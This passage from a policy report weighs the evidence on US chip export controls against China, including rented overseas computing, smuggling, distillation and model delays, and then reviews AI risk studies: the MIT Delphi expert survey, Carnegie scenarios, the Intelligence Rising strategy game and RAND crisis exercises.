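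The government is also divided. BIS said the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed the rule. The rule appeared days after Huang, the best-known opponent of chip controls, resigned from Nvidia over an affair with a businesswoman whom American officials suspect of spying for China. Trump helped him get his job back on 23 November. The timing fits the idea that Huang's influence had been holding the controls back, but the scandal also drew attention to chip smuggling, which alone could have prompted the rule.

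### How fewer chips slow a developer

Training a model of a given size on a given amount of data takes a fixed number of operations, so a developer with fewer chips has to train for longer or train a smaller model. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, a plausible rate for an H100, a training run of 10^26 operations takes about ten weeks with 40,000 chips, more than nine months with 10,000, and more than ten years with 750. Under the November limit, a developer renting computing abroad without a licence can therefore run modest projects but not train a frontier model.

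Developers need chips to serve customers as well as to train models. Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them* reported in 2025 that Chinese developers were suffering slowdowns and dropped connections, and Moonshot acknowledged complaints that its new Kimi K2 model was very slow. Open-weight releases partly solve this problem, since a foreign company can run the model on chips that the model's developer can't buy.

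### How computing power gets through

80,000 Hours expects about two-thirds of China's AI computing power to come from American chips by the end of 2027, despite five years of export controls. Chinese companies buy some of these chips legally. In 2026 they bought over a million Nvidia graphics cards, which are meant for gaming and design and fall just below the export limits. Others are smuggled. In one case, smugglers replaced the labels on Nvidia chips with those of an invented brand, and their network moved or tried to move at least $160 million worth of chips.

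Renting computing power overseas was the largest channel. Before the new rule, the Institute for Progress forecast that overseas data centres would supply nearly a third of China's advanced computing power by the end of 2027, and smuggled chips another 7 per cent (The Business Times, *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit*, 2026). A developer that lost a third of its computing power would need 50 per cent longer for the same training run. In 2025, four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives because sending the training data over the internet could have taken months.

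Enforcement can reduce physical shipments of chips. After Washington threatened to restrict shipments to Malaysia, the country began requiring export permits, and China's imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80 per cent. But Chinese customers can still rent servers that stay in Malaysia, so the fall in imports doesn't show an equal fall in the computing power available to them. The November rule covers such rentals above its threshold. A company could still rent from several small, unconnected data centres, though this would be awkward for one large training run.

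Distillation, which trains one model on another's answers, doesn't require developers to import more chips. The Institute for Progress estimates that it helps Chinese developers as much as having four times as many chips would. Anthropic says it linked nearly 200 million exchanges with its Claude models to suspected distillation by Chinese developers, including Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu (also called Z.ai). Moonshot denies that distillation explains the performance of its Kimi K3 model and credits changes in the model's architecture instead. Outsiders can't easily settle the dispute, because the number of exchanges shows that somebody collected many answers but not how much those answers improved a particular model. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the accusation.

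China's last way around the controls is to make its own chips. Huawei, its leading chip designer, is short of the fast memory that AI chips need. Only about 16 per cent of Huawei's 2026 AI chips used Chinese-made memory, and the rest relied on stockpiles, smuggling or slower substitutes. Its next chip, the Ascend 950DT, should perform 2 quadrillion low-precision operations a second, according to Tom's Hardware, compared with 35 to 50 quadrillion for Nvidia's Rubin. Huawei compensates by linking many chips together. Silicon UK's *Chinese Companies Showcase AI Advancements* reported in 2025 that a Huawei cluster of 384 chips beat an Nvidia cluster on some measures. But this approach uses up chips quickly, and 80,000 Hours estimates that America produces about 50 times as much AI computing power as China.

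### Delays at Zhipu and Moonshot

Two Chinese developers, Zhipu and Moonshot, seem to be slowing down. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters report from late November 2026, says Zhipu missed its November target for GLM-5.5, a model with roughly 3 trillion parameters, and released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, in the meantime. Moonshot released major models in July 2025, January 2026 and July 2026. A person familiar with its operations estimated that the next, Kimi K4, might not arrive until the middle of 2027, and that the usual six-month gap between releases could grow to a year or more if Moonshot lost all its overseas computing power.

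Zhipu's delay has already happened, but the November rule can hardly have caused it, since the rule took effect late in the month Zhipu had planned to release the model, and existing suppliers have until February to get licences. Tom's Hardware attributes the delay to a lack of chips, while the Reuters source said that better safeguards against distillation were part of the cause and that the new rule could add to the delay. Moonshot's delay is still a forecast that assumes a complete cut-off. All these details come from anonymous sources, and a company that is behind schedule may prefer to blame the US government.

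Early signs suggest that the rule is affecting supply. Moonshot reportedly abandoned a $150 million deal for Nvidia chips in Indonesia, and Nvidia reportedly told manufacturers to stop shipping servers to four Southeast Asian countries. Moonshot has also been looking for computing power in Europe, but the rule applies there too.

China's best models were about half a year behind American ones in late 2026, as they had been for most of the previous two years. American developers were adding computing power very quickly throughout that period, so Chinese developers had to improve just as quickly to stay six months behind. The steady lag therefore doesn't show that the controls have no effect. Lin's *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* reports that Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the gap to widen in the near term.

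### Separating chips from other causes

The size of the lag can't show how much effect the controls had, because too much changed at once. American developers were blocking distillation, Chinese developers were moving to unfamiliar Huawei hardware, and the Chinese government was discouraging purchases of some American chips that the US government would have allowed. The 13-month lag that researchers expect from computing power alone is only an estimate, and nobody has observed how Chinese AI would have developed without the controls.

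Chan suggests telling the causes apart by which releases are delayed. Developers use distillation, or training on other models' answers, mainly in post-training, which refines an existing model for particular tasks, so blocking it should soon slow their minor updates. Limits on rented computing should instead delay flagship models, which need long pretraining runs. If Moonshot kept releasing minor updates on time but Kimi K4 came very late, a lack of computing power would be the more likely explanation.

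Another test is to compare developers. Paul Triolo, a consultant whom VOA interviewed, says Moonshot and Alibaba depend more on overseas data centres than do developers that train on a mixture of Nvidia and Chinese hardware. Zhipu and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei. If Moonshot and Alibaba fall behind those two after February 2027, the November rule probably had an effect. If all four slow down together, a shared cause, such as better protection against distillation, is more likely. One complication is that Moonshot has reportedly been distilling from Google's and Meta's models instead of Anthropic's and OpenAI's.

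### What China can withhold

China dominates the supply of other minerals besides rare earths, producing 99 per cent of the world's primary gallium and about 80 per cent of its natural graphite, according to American government estimates in The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026). China's October 2025 rules on goods made abroad copied a method the United States used in 2020, when it barred companies anywhere from supplying Huawei with products made with American parts or equipment. Henry Farrell, in Swanson and Tobin (2025), *China's rare-earth restrictions aim to beat US at its own game*, said China had learned to "take a leaf from the US playbook".

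| Date | Washington | Beijing |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Tightens controls on chip production | Bans exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the US |
| April 2025 | Announces global tariffs | Restricts seven rare earths |
| September and October 2025 | Extends restrictions to companies that blacklisted firms own | Restricts more rare earths and related goods |
| November 2025 | Suspends that extension for a year | Suspends the October rules and the mineral ban |
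| January 2026 | Allows some H200 sales | Tells companies to hold off buying |
| November 2026 | Restricts rented computing | Threatens countermeasures, then extends the suspension of the mineral ban |

The American concession of November 2025 is the best evidence that China's leverage works. Washington suspended the Affiliates Rule, which had closed a loophole for subsidiaries, and Swanson (2025), in *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" For One Year*, notes that the suspension followed trade talks with China. For about a year afterward, under a tacit bargain, Washington avoided new technology controls and China kept exporting minerals. China's leverage did not prevent the rule of November 2026. Beijing may have decided that its threat to cut off minerals was worth more if it didn't use it yet. It extended the suspension of its ban on critical mineral exports only until 27 January 2027, and VOA's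 *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) adds that general licensing requirements remain. Rare-earth shipments were also still far below their earlier level, so some pressure had continued during the truce.

When Beijing told Chinese companies to hold off on buying Nvidia's H200 chips, it gave up computing power they badly needed. But it also protected the market for Chinese chipmakers and avoided relying on a supply that Washington could later threaten to cut. The plan to keep China dependent on American chips works only if China is willing to buy them.

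China also has some leverage through its models, which many foreign start-ups and researchers have built on because they are cheap and open. In July 2026 Xi Jinping promoted Chinese open-source models at a conference in Shanghai, while regulators were reportedly discussing limits on foreign access to the best ones (Tan, 2026, *China wants the world to use its AI*). In October the government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) lists the thresholds for models as 10^26 training operations, 2 trillion parameters, or a place among the world's top ten. GLM-5.5 would exceed the parameter threshold. News reports differ on whether a model must also have used data that the government considers important.

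Officials gave safety reasons for the proposal, including the risk that someone would use a model to attack critical infrastructure. The draft exempts technology that is already public and offers automatic licences for open-source exports, so it would not end open releases immediately. Thorbecke's *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* argues that Beijing is signalling that it could end them. Beijing can't withdraw models that people have already downloaded, so its leverage is over future versions. The draft also exempts access through developers' own online services, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Foreign users who moved from downloaded models to those services would be easier to monitor and cut off.

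### Do the controls buy time for safety?

80,000 Hours makes the most persuasive argument that chip controls reduce danger. If China keeps pace largely by using American chips and copying American models, Washington could block both and then slow AI development without losing its lead. The controls would therefore weaken the argument, made by many Americans, that their country can't slow down because China would catch up. They would also cost the American industry little during a chip shortage, because other customers would buy the chips.

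The evidence supports the first half of this argument, that the controls hurt Chinese developers, fairly well. These developers rent chips remotely and risk using smuggled ones, which would make little sense if the controls had no effect, and enforcement in Malaysia worked quickly. The second half, that American developers would use their lead to work on safety, is untested. The export rules don't require them to spend an extra six months on it, and they could just as well use the time to get further ahead.

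It is also unclear whether the controls achieve their official purpose of limiting military AI. The evidence of delays comes from companies that sell chatbots and programming tools. An army may need much less computing power than Moonshot, and the Chinese government could give the army priority if chips ran short.

### Do they hasten self-sufficiency?

The Hindustan Times opinion article *China's Z.ai and America's Self-Defeating AI Strategy* (August 2025) argued that the controls had already failed. Zhipu was on an American blacklist, yet it had launched a model that ran on only eight H20 chips. The article also said Huawei's chips were quickly filling the gap left by the controls. But running a model takes far less computing power than training one, so the eight chips were weak evidence of what Zhipu needed to build its next model, and fifteen months later the company was behind schedule.

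The broader argument is stronger. DeepSeek is moving its software from Nvidia's CUDA to Huawei's equivalent, which weakens the habit of using CUDA that made Nvidia hard to replace. The day after the November rule came out, shares in Zhipu and another developer, MiniMax, fell by more than 6 per cent at their lowest, while shares in SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, rose by as much as 9 per cent. Investors evidently expected the rule to hurt Chinese developers and help Chinese chipmakers.

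Both effects can be real because they occur at different times. Chan thinks the shift to domestic chips will leave China further behind at first and less vulnerable later. If so, American leverage is greatest now and shrinks as Washington uses it. But loosening the controls might not preserve that leverage, because Beijing's reaction to the H200 suggests that it wants independence even when Washington is willing to sell. The clearest sign that the shift had succeeded would be a near-frontier Chinese model trained entirely on domestic chips. Triolo calls 2027 "a critical year" for finding out whether those chips can sustain long training runs.

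### Tension and Taiwan

Chip controls have repeatedly provoked retaliation. China responded to chip restrictions in December 2024 by banning mineral exports. Its wider export rules of October 2025 led Trump to threaten an additional 100 per cent tariff. After the US rule of November 2026, China's foreign ministry accused Washington of "economic coercion", according to Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips*.

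The response was mild. The day after China threatened countermeasures, Xi broke with protocol to greet Trump at Shenzhen airport. Their governments also promised more cooperation on AI, as NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* reports. Analysts cited in the article thought Xi was relying on Trump to restrain officials who wanted tougher controls. On that view, the calm depends on the two leaders' relationship. So far the controls have raised tension mainly over trade, and both governments have found ways to reduce it.

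Export controls might also make a war over Taiwan more likely. TSMC makes its most advanced chips mostly on the island, and a war would probably stop production. As long as China depends on those chips, it has an economic reason to avoid a war. If controls cut China off while its rivals continue to buy, it has less to lose, and stopping production would hurt the United States more than China. An attack that stopped production would be a drastic version of the sabotage described in MAIM. A government that expected to fall permanently behind might also prefer to act before the gap grew.

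This reasoning is coherent, but it assumes that the controls have cut China off from TSMC's chips. If two-thirds of China's computing power will still come from American chips in 2027, the controls haven't done so, because TSMC makes most of those chips. Capturing the factories would also be of little use, since they need machines and parts from countries that would probably stop supplying them. China claimed Taiwan long before anyone trained a frontier model, so chips are at most one of several considerations.

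There is also no public evidence that the controls have changed Beijing's military plans. China has not attacked Taiwan since 2022, but this is weak evidence that the controls work, because wars of this size are rare and China has other reasons for restraint, including the risk of fighting the United States. Xi pressed Trump over Taiwan in Shenzhen, but the Chinese account of the talks did not mention chip controls, according to HeadTopics' *Xi gains strategic space as Trump touts pomp of third summit* (2026).

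The argument would be stronger if the November rule worked and China lost most of its access to TSMC's chips, or if China no longer needed them because Huawei had caught up. Selling China more chips would preserve its economic reason for restraint only if Beijing let its companies depend on them, and in early 2026 it chose not to.

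## Expert surveys, scenarios and strategy games

AI has never led to lasting domination or a war between great powers, so nobody can measure how often it does. Researchers have instead asked experts for probabilities, written scenarios for governments to plan around, and had people play the leaders of rival states and companies.

### How the MIT Delphi study worked

In a Delphi study, a panel of experts answers the same questions several times. After each round, the experts see the group's anonymous answers and reasons, and may change their own. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study of 272 experts from 37 countries. It had three rounds, in September, October and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all three.

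Saeri and colleagues emailed people from a database of authors and conference attendees, asked participants to nominate colleagues, approached professional networks and let others nominate themselves. Participants needed two years of relevant work or three substantial research contributions. Of the 826 people invited from the database or on a colleague's nomination, a fifth took part. The researchers acknowledge that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than experts in general. Nearly four-fifths of the participants who gave a location were in North America or Europe, and only nine said they worked for a frontier AI company.

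The panel assessed the 24 risks in the MIT repository, but each expert rated only the risks they claimed to know about. Eighty claimed expertise in power centralization and 68 in competitive dynamics. For each risk they rated, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic, for the five years to September 2030. The scale covered ten areas of harm: physical harm, infrastructure, property, financial loss, the environment, toxic or malicious content, unequal treatment, human and civil rights, democratic norms, and privacy.

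The experts did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", organisations and governments add no new precautions specific to AI. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. The researchers deliberately left those efforts vague, so one expert may have imagined antitrust cases and another only a duty to report accidents.

### The ratings for power and competition

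Both of the risks closest to this subject were among the five that the panel judged most severe.

| Risk | Mean severity, from 1 to 5 | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual (95% interval) | Chance with pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
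| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | 5–10% |

The order within the five means little, since only 0.05 points separate first from last. The panel also gave most of the risks, 18 of 24, at least a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe under business as usual.

The difference between the scenarios is more informative. Mitigations cut the estimate for competitive dynamics by more than half, but the estimate for power centralization stayed above 10 per cent, as did those for dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, and inequality and unemployment. Saeri and colleagues suggest that some risks may have fallen further because they started higher. But power centralization started higher than competitive dynamics and fell less, so that can't explain the difference between them. Chance might explain some of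 it, though, because the intervals are so wide.

The experts' comments suggest another reason. One thought developers could ease a race with a little coordination, for example by setting up a jointly owned insurer that polices its members. Another, commenting on power centralization, wrote that pragmatic mitigations "target safety, not competition" and that antitrust cases move slowly. Similarly, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* says that structural problems may call for competition policy and labour protections as well as safeguards on models.

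The 18 per cent is an average and could hide sharp disagreement. If 20 experts put the chance at 60 per cent and 60 put it at 4 per cent, the average would be 18 per cent, although no expert gave that figure. Saeri and colleagues do report wide disagreement about the chance of catastrophe, particularly for risks such as power centralization that have no historical record.

### What a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe means

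The study classes a harm as catastrophic if it kills more than a million people or costs more than $100 billion. One participant pointed out that a million software engineers earning $100,000 each would lose that much in a year without work, which could happen even in a flourishing future. $100 billion is less than Nvidia's revenue in a single quarter of 2026 and less than a thousandth of the world's annual output.

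The financial threshold is also much lower than the threshold for deaths. American regulators usually value preventing one death at more than $10 million. By that standard, $100 billion is equivalent to fewer than 10,000 deaths.

Two experts could therefore both answer 10 per cent even if one put 9 percentage points on a financial loss and 1 on permanent authoritarian rule, while the other did the reverse. The figure also doesn't show how likely much larger losses are. If each tenfold increase in the size of a loss made it a fifth as likely, a 10 per cent chance of losing $100 billion would mean a 2 per cent chance of losing $1 trillion and a 0.4 per cent chance of losing $10 trillion.

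The experts' comments on power centralization show that they had different harms in mind. One was thinking of larger companies driving start-ups out of business, at a cost to investors of up to $10 billion. Another imagined three AI companies selling data to a government that used it for surveillance. The scale may also understate political harm, because it rates an authoritarian takeover as only "severe", one level below catastrophic, unless the takeover becomes locked in or crosses another threshold for catastrophic harm.

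Saeri and colleagues say that many risk-governance frameworks would treat a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe within five years as intolerable. The guidelines they cite are for American dams, whose failure can kill people. The comparison with dams is reasonable for a catastrophe that kills a million people, but much weaker for one that costs $100 billion.

### Other rankings of AI risks

The study's second ranking differs from its first. All 272 experts could choose the three risks that concerned them most. If they had chosen at random, each risk would have been on 12.5 per cent of the lists. Power centralization was on 23.5 per cent, second only to weapons and cyberattacks at 26.8 per cent. People who weren't experts in power centralization also answered this question, so its high severity rating can't be entirely due to specialists who worry most about their own subject. Competitive dynamics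 was not in the top five, perhaps because some experts saw it as a cause of other harms.

Forecasting tournaments give much lower probabilities. Saeri and colleagues cite estimates of between 0.01 and 0.35 per cent for an AI catastrophe by 2030, but one of those tournaments defined a catastrophe as roughly 800 million deaths. A forecaster could, without contradiction, put the chance of 800 million deaths at 0.1 per cent and the chance of a $100 billion loss at 18 per cent. The two sets of numbers can't be merged without knowing how each person's probability declines as the harm grows, which neither source provides.

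Some of the gap may still be real disagreement. Saeri and colleagues cite research showing that subject experts often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) do. The Delphi experts were not chosen for their forecasting record.

Readers can't add up the study's probabilities either, because one war could count as a catastrophe under several of the 24 headings. The researchers did not ask for the chance of at least one catastrophe.

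Large companies seem to have different priorities from the panel. *Unmitigated?* (2026) compares the AI risks that the world's largest companies acknowledge with the Delphi ratings, and finds no relationship between how severe the experts consider a risk and companies' acknowledgement of it. For the scenario with mitigations, the correlation was −0.26, on a scale where 1 would mean identical rankings and −1 opposite ones. The 95 per cent interval runs from −0.65 to 0.20, which is compatible with a moderate negative relationship but not with close agreement. This doesn't show that the experts are wrong, because a company may mainly acknowledge risks to itself, and it has little reason to list a concentration of power it expects to gain from.

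The panel is not independent of the arguments it seems to support. Saeri and colleagues interpret its answers using *Gradual Disempowerment* and the 2013 race model, which many of the participants had probably read. Participants also read one another's comments, which can spread mistakes. One wrote that the ten largest companies' share of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, had roughly quadrupled in five years to 38 per cent, but it was already above a quarter in 2020.

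The forecast period ends in September 2030. It should be possible to tell by then whether any AI-related loss exceeded $100 billion, but much harder to establish that power centralization caused it.

### Carnegie's four futures for middle powers

Scenario planners describe several possible futures and ask what a government should do in each, usually without estimating how likely they are. After the June ban on foreign access to Anthropic's models, Winter-Levy (2026) and two colleagues at the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, did this for middle powers in *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*.

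The four futures differ in how fast frontier AI progresses and in how far the leading models outperform cheaper ones, including those that anyone can download. The paper calls this second variable the "frontier premium".

In "Chokepoint World", progress is fast and the premium is large. Developers have learned to prevent distillation, export controls help the United States keep its lead in chips, and American models pull away from Chinese ones. Washington then has both a reason and the ability to restrict the best models. Dependence is greatest in this future, because a country that loses access has no good substitute and falls further behind every month.

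The name "Tiered Access" fits slow progress with a large premium. Middle powers would still need the leaders' models, but would have more time to negotiate terms or develop their own. "Transform or Die" fits fast progress with a small premium. Cheap models would make losing access to the leaders' models less damaging, and the main danger would be that companies and ministries could not reorganise quickly enough to use them. "Adopt for Advantage" fits slow progress with a small premium. Ding's argument that countries gain most by spreading a technology widely would be strongest in this scenario. Countries would still need chips and data centres to run the free models, so they could still depend on the suppliers.

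Winter-Levy and his co-authors admit that the variables are connected, since training methods that need huge amounts of computing power may both speed up progress and favour the leader. Faster progress also widens the leader's advantage, because the same lag in months becomes a larger gap in capability. A government that expects rapid progress should therefore treat Chokepoint World as more likely than a four-box grid implies.

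The paper mainly recommends finding leverage at a chokepoint in the supply chain, which it describes as useful in almost every future and most useful in the dangerous ones. The Netherlands and Taiwan already have such leverage, but most countries can't acquire it quickly. As evidence that early bets pay off, the paper cites Taiwan's investment in semiconductors in the 1980s and China's in electric vehicles in the 2010s. Both succeeded, but a government considering a similar bet would also want to know how many others failed.

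Brookings is more hopeful about cooperation, and argues that middle powers can preserve a meaningful choice of technology if they act together. Acting together could conflict with bargaining alone, because a country that controls a chokepoint may get better terms by itself, and the others would have much less to offer without that country.

The Carnegie paper doesn't give probabilities, so later events can't prove it wrong as they could a forecast. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from another American think tank, similarly examines how AGI would affect rivalry between the United States and China without predicting whether or when it will arrive. The premium, at least, can be measured, and Mozilla's estimate of the open-weight lag suggests that it was still fairly small in September 2026.

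### Who played Intelligence Rising, and what they did

Unlike surveys and scenarios, strategy games require players to respond to one another. In Intelligence Rising, two teams play the American and Chinese governments and two play technology companies such as Alphabet and Tencent. In each turn, which covers about two years, a team chooses two policy actions and divides its research capacity among possible advances in AI, without knowing what the others have chosen. A facilitator then decides what happens, sometimes by rolling dice. The most powerful technology in the game is "radically transformative AI", which would change society about as much as farming or the steam engine did.

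*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reports on 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. The players came from AI companies, insurers, think tanks and universities, and five games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members work on AI risk. At least 39 games included someone working in, or training for, AI development or governance. Twenty-one games took place in Britain, seven in the United States and none in China.

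Some patterns recurred:

- Companies raced one another and told governments that safety mattered, but often gave it a low priority themselves.
- Companies lined up with their own governments, and the two Chinese teams often acted as one.
- States and companies stole research through cyberattacks, which could wipe out a lead late in the game.
- The side that was behind often attacked to stop the leader from deploying radically transformative AI.
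- Agreements to slow down or develop the technology jointly were rare, and somebody usually cheated.

No team delayed deploying radically transformative AI because of imminent safety concerns, although the facilitator offered that choice in almost every game. The games that ended well nearly always involved coordination between states, and often an earlier pause in development.

In about a third of the most recent games, China seized TSMC's factories in Taiwan, mainly to get computing power. The seizures slowed AI development but did not stop it. The players acted out the argument that chip shortages could lead to war, but they faced no real consequences for their decisions.

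Players often rejected the idea that a single company could become rich enough to control the future. The facilitators suspect this was a failure of imagination and point to the East India Company, a dominant power in the eighteenth century. However, the players' doubts were reasonable if they expected companies to stay as closely matched as frontier developers were in 2026.

### Results that the rules helped to produce

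Some of these findings are partly consequences of the game's design. Gruetzemacher and colleagues conclude that governments react too slowly, but they built the game so that companies would race ahead and create problems unless governments acted early. They also found that nationalising an AI company was easier in China, but the facilitator could demand an extra test when an American team tried it, to represent opposition in Congress or a legal challenge. That rule may be realistic, but the games aren't evidence that it is.

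The players themselves chose not to delay deployment, which makes their refusal better evidence, but the rules encouraged it. Teams won by meeting set conditions, and they often reached radically transformative AI on the last turn. No one could then reward restraint or punish recklessness in a later round, whereas real governments and companies have to live with the consequences of their decisions.

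The way the games were recorded is another weakness. The same three people designed the game, ran it and reported the results, and they had completed forms for only 17 of the 43 games. Accounts of the other games relied more on memory, and most of the patterns are reported with phrases such as "quite a few games" instead of counts. Alexander Saeri led both the Delphi study and the discussion in which the facilitators identified the patterns, so the two pieces of research are not entirely independent.

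Players generally portrayed China as at least as careful about AI safety as the United States, and more consistent. Most players were American or European, so this is evidence of what Western participants believe about China, but weak evidence of how Chinese leaders would behave.

A few of these patterns can be roughly checked against events since 2024. The games included a conflict between the American government and a technology company over autonomous weapons, and one has since occurred. In quite a few games, the company agreed to build the weapons in return for resources or favourable policies, whereas Anthropic kept its restriction and lost the Pentagon's business. Anthropic also limited the release of Mythos Preview for safety reasons in April 2026, showing more restraint than companies did at the end of the games. But that decision did not come at the end of a race, so it is only a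 weak counterexample.

The game's pace of AI progress has proved more realistic. Its designers made AI advance faster in the game than they expected it to in reality, so that players would take that possibility seriously. By 2024, the designers found the faster schedule surprisingly accurate.

### RAND's crisis exercises

RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises focus on how one government would respond to a crisis. Players act as the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the president's most senior security officials, and recommend what the government should do. RAND runs the exercises on a platform called Infinite Potential. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) explains that each scenario is both an immediate crisis for national or economic security and a sign of where AI might lead.

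Policymakers, researchers, technologists and business leaders played nine scenarios a total of 52 times in about a year, according to Girven, a member of the RAND team. Each session lasted two hours, and the total came to more than 1,400 player hours, or about 13 people a session. RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* now says it has run hundreds of simulations.

The exercises are mainly meant to show what a government should have ready. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) proposes monitoring the spread of dangerous capabilities, improving biological surveillance and early warning, and strengthening intelligence and counterintelligence. Such measures can be useful even if the crisis in the scenario never happens.

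These exercises are less informative about races. All the players are on the American side and the designers supply the crisis, so a session can't show whether rivals would have avoided the crisis or how they would respond to the committee's decision. Each scenario is also run only a few times. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) bases its findings on four runs.

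Running a strategy game repeatedly could provide stronger evidence if its designers varied the rules. For example, they could randomly assign groups to two versions of the same scenario, one in which a rival's promise to slow down can be verified and one in which it can't, and count how often the groups in each version race. A difference would show that verification affected the players' decisions. To find out whether it would affect real leaders, the designers would need to recruit more people who have held leadership jobs, including some from China.
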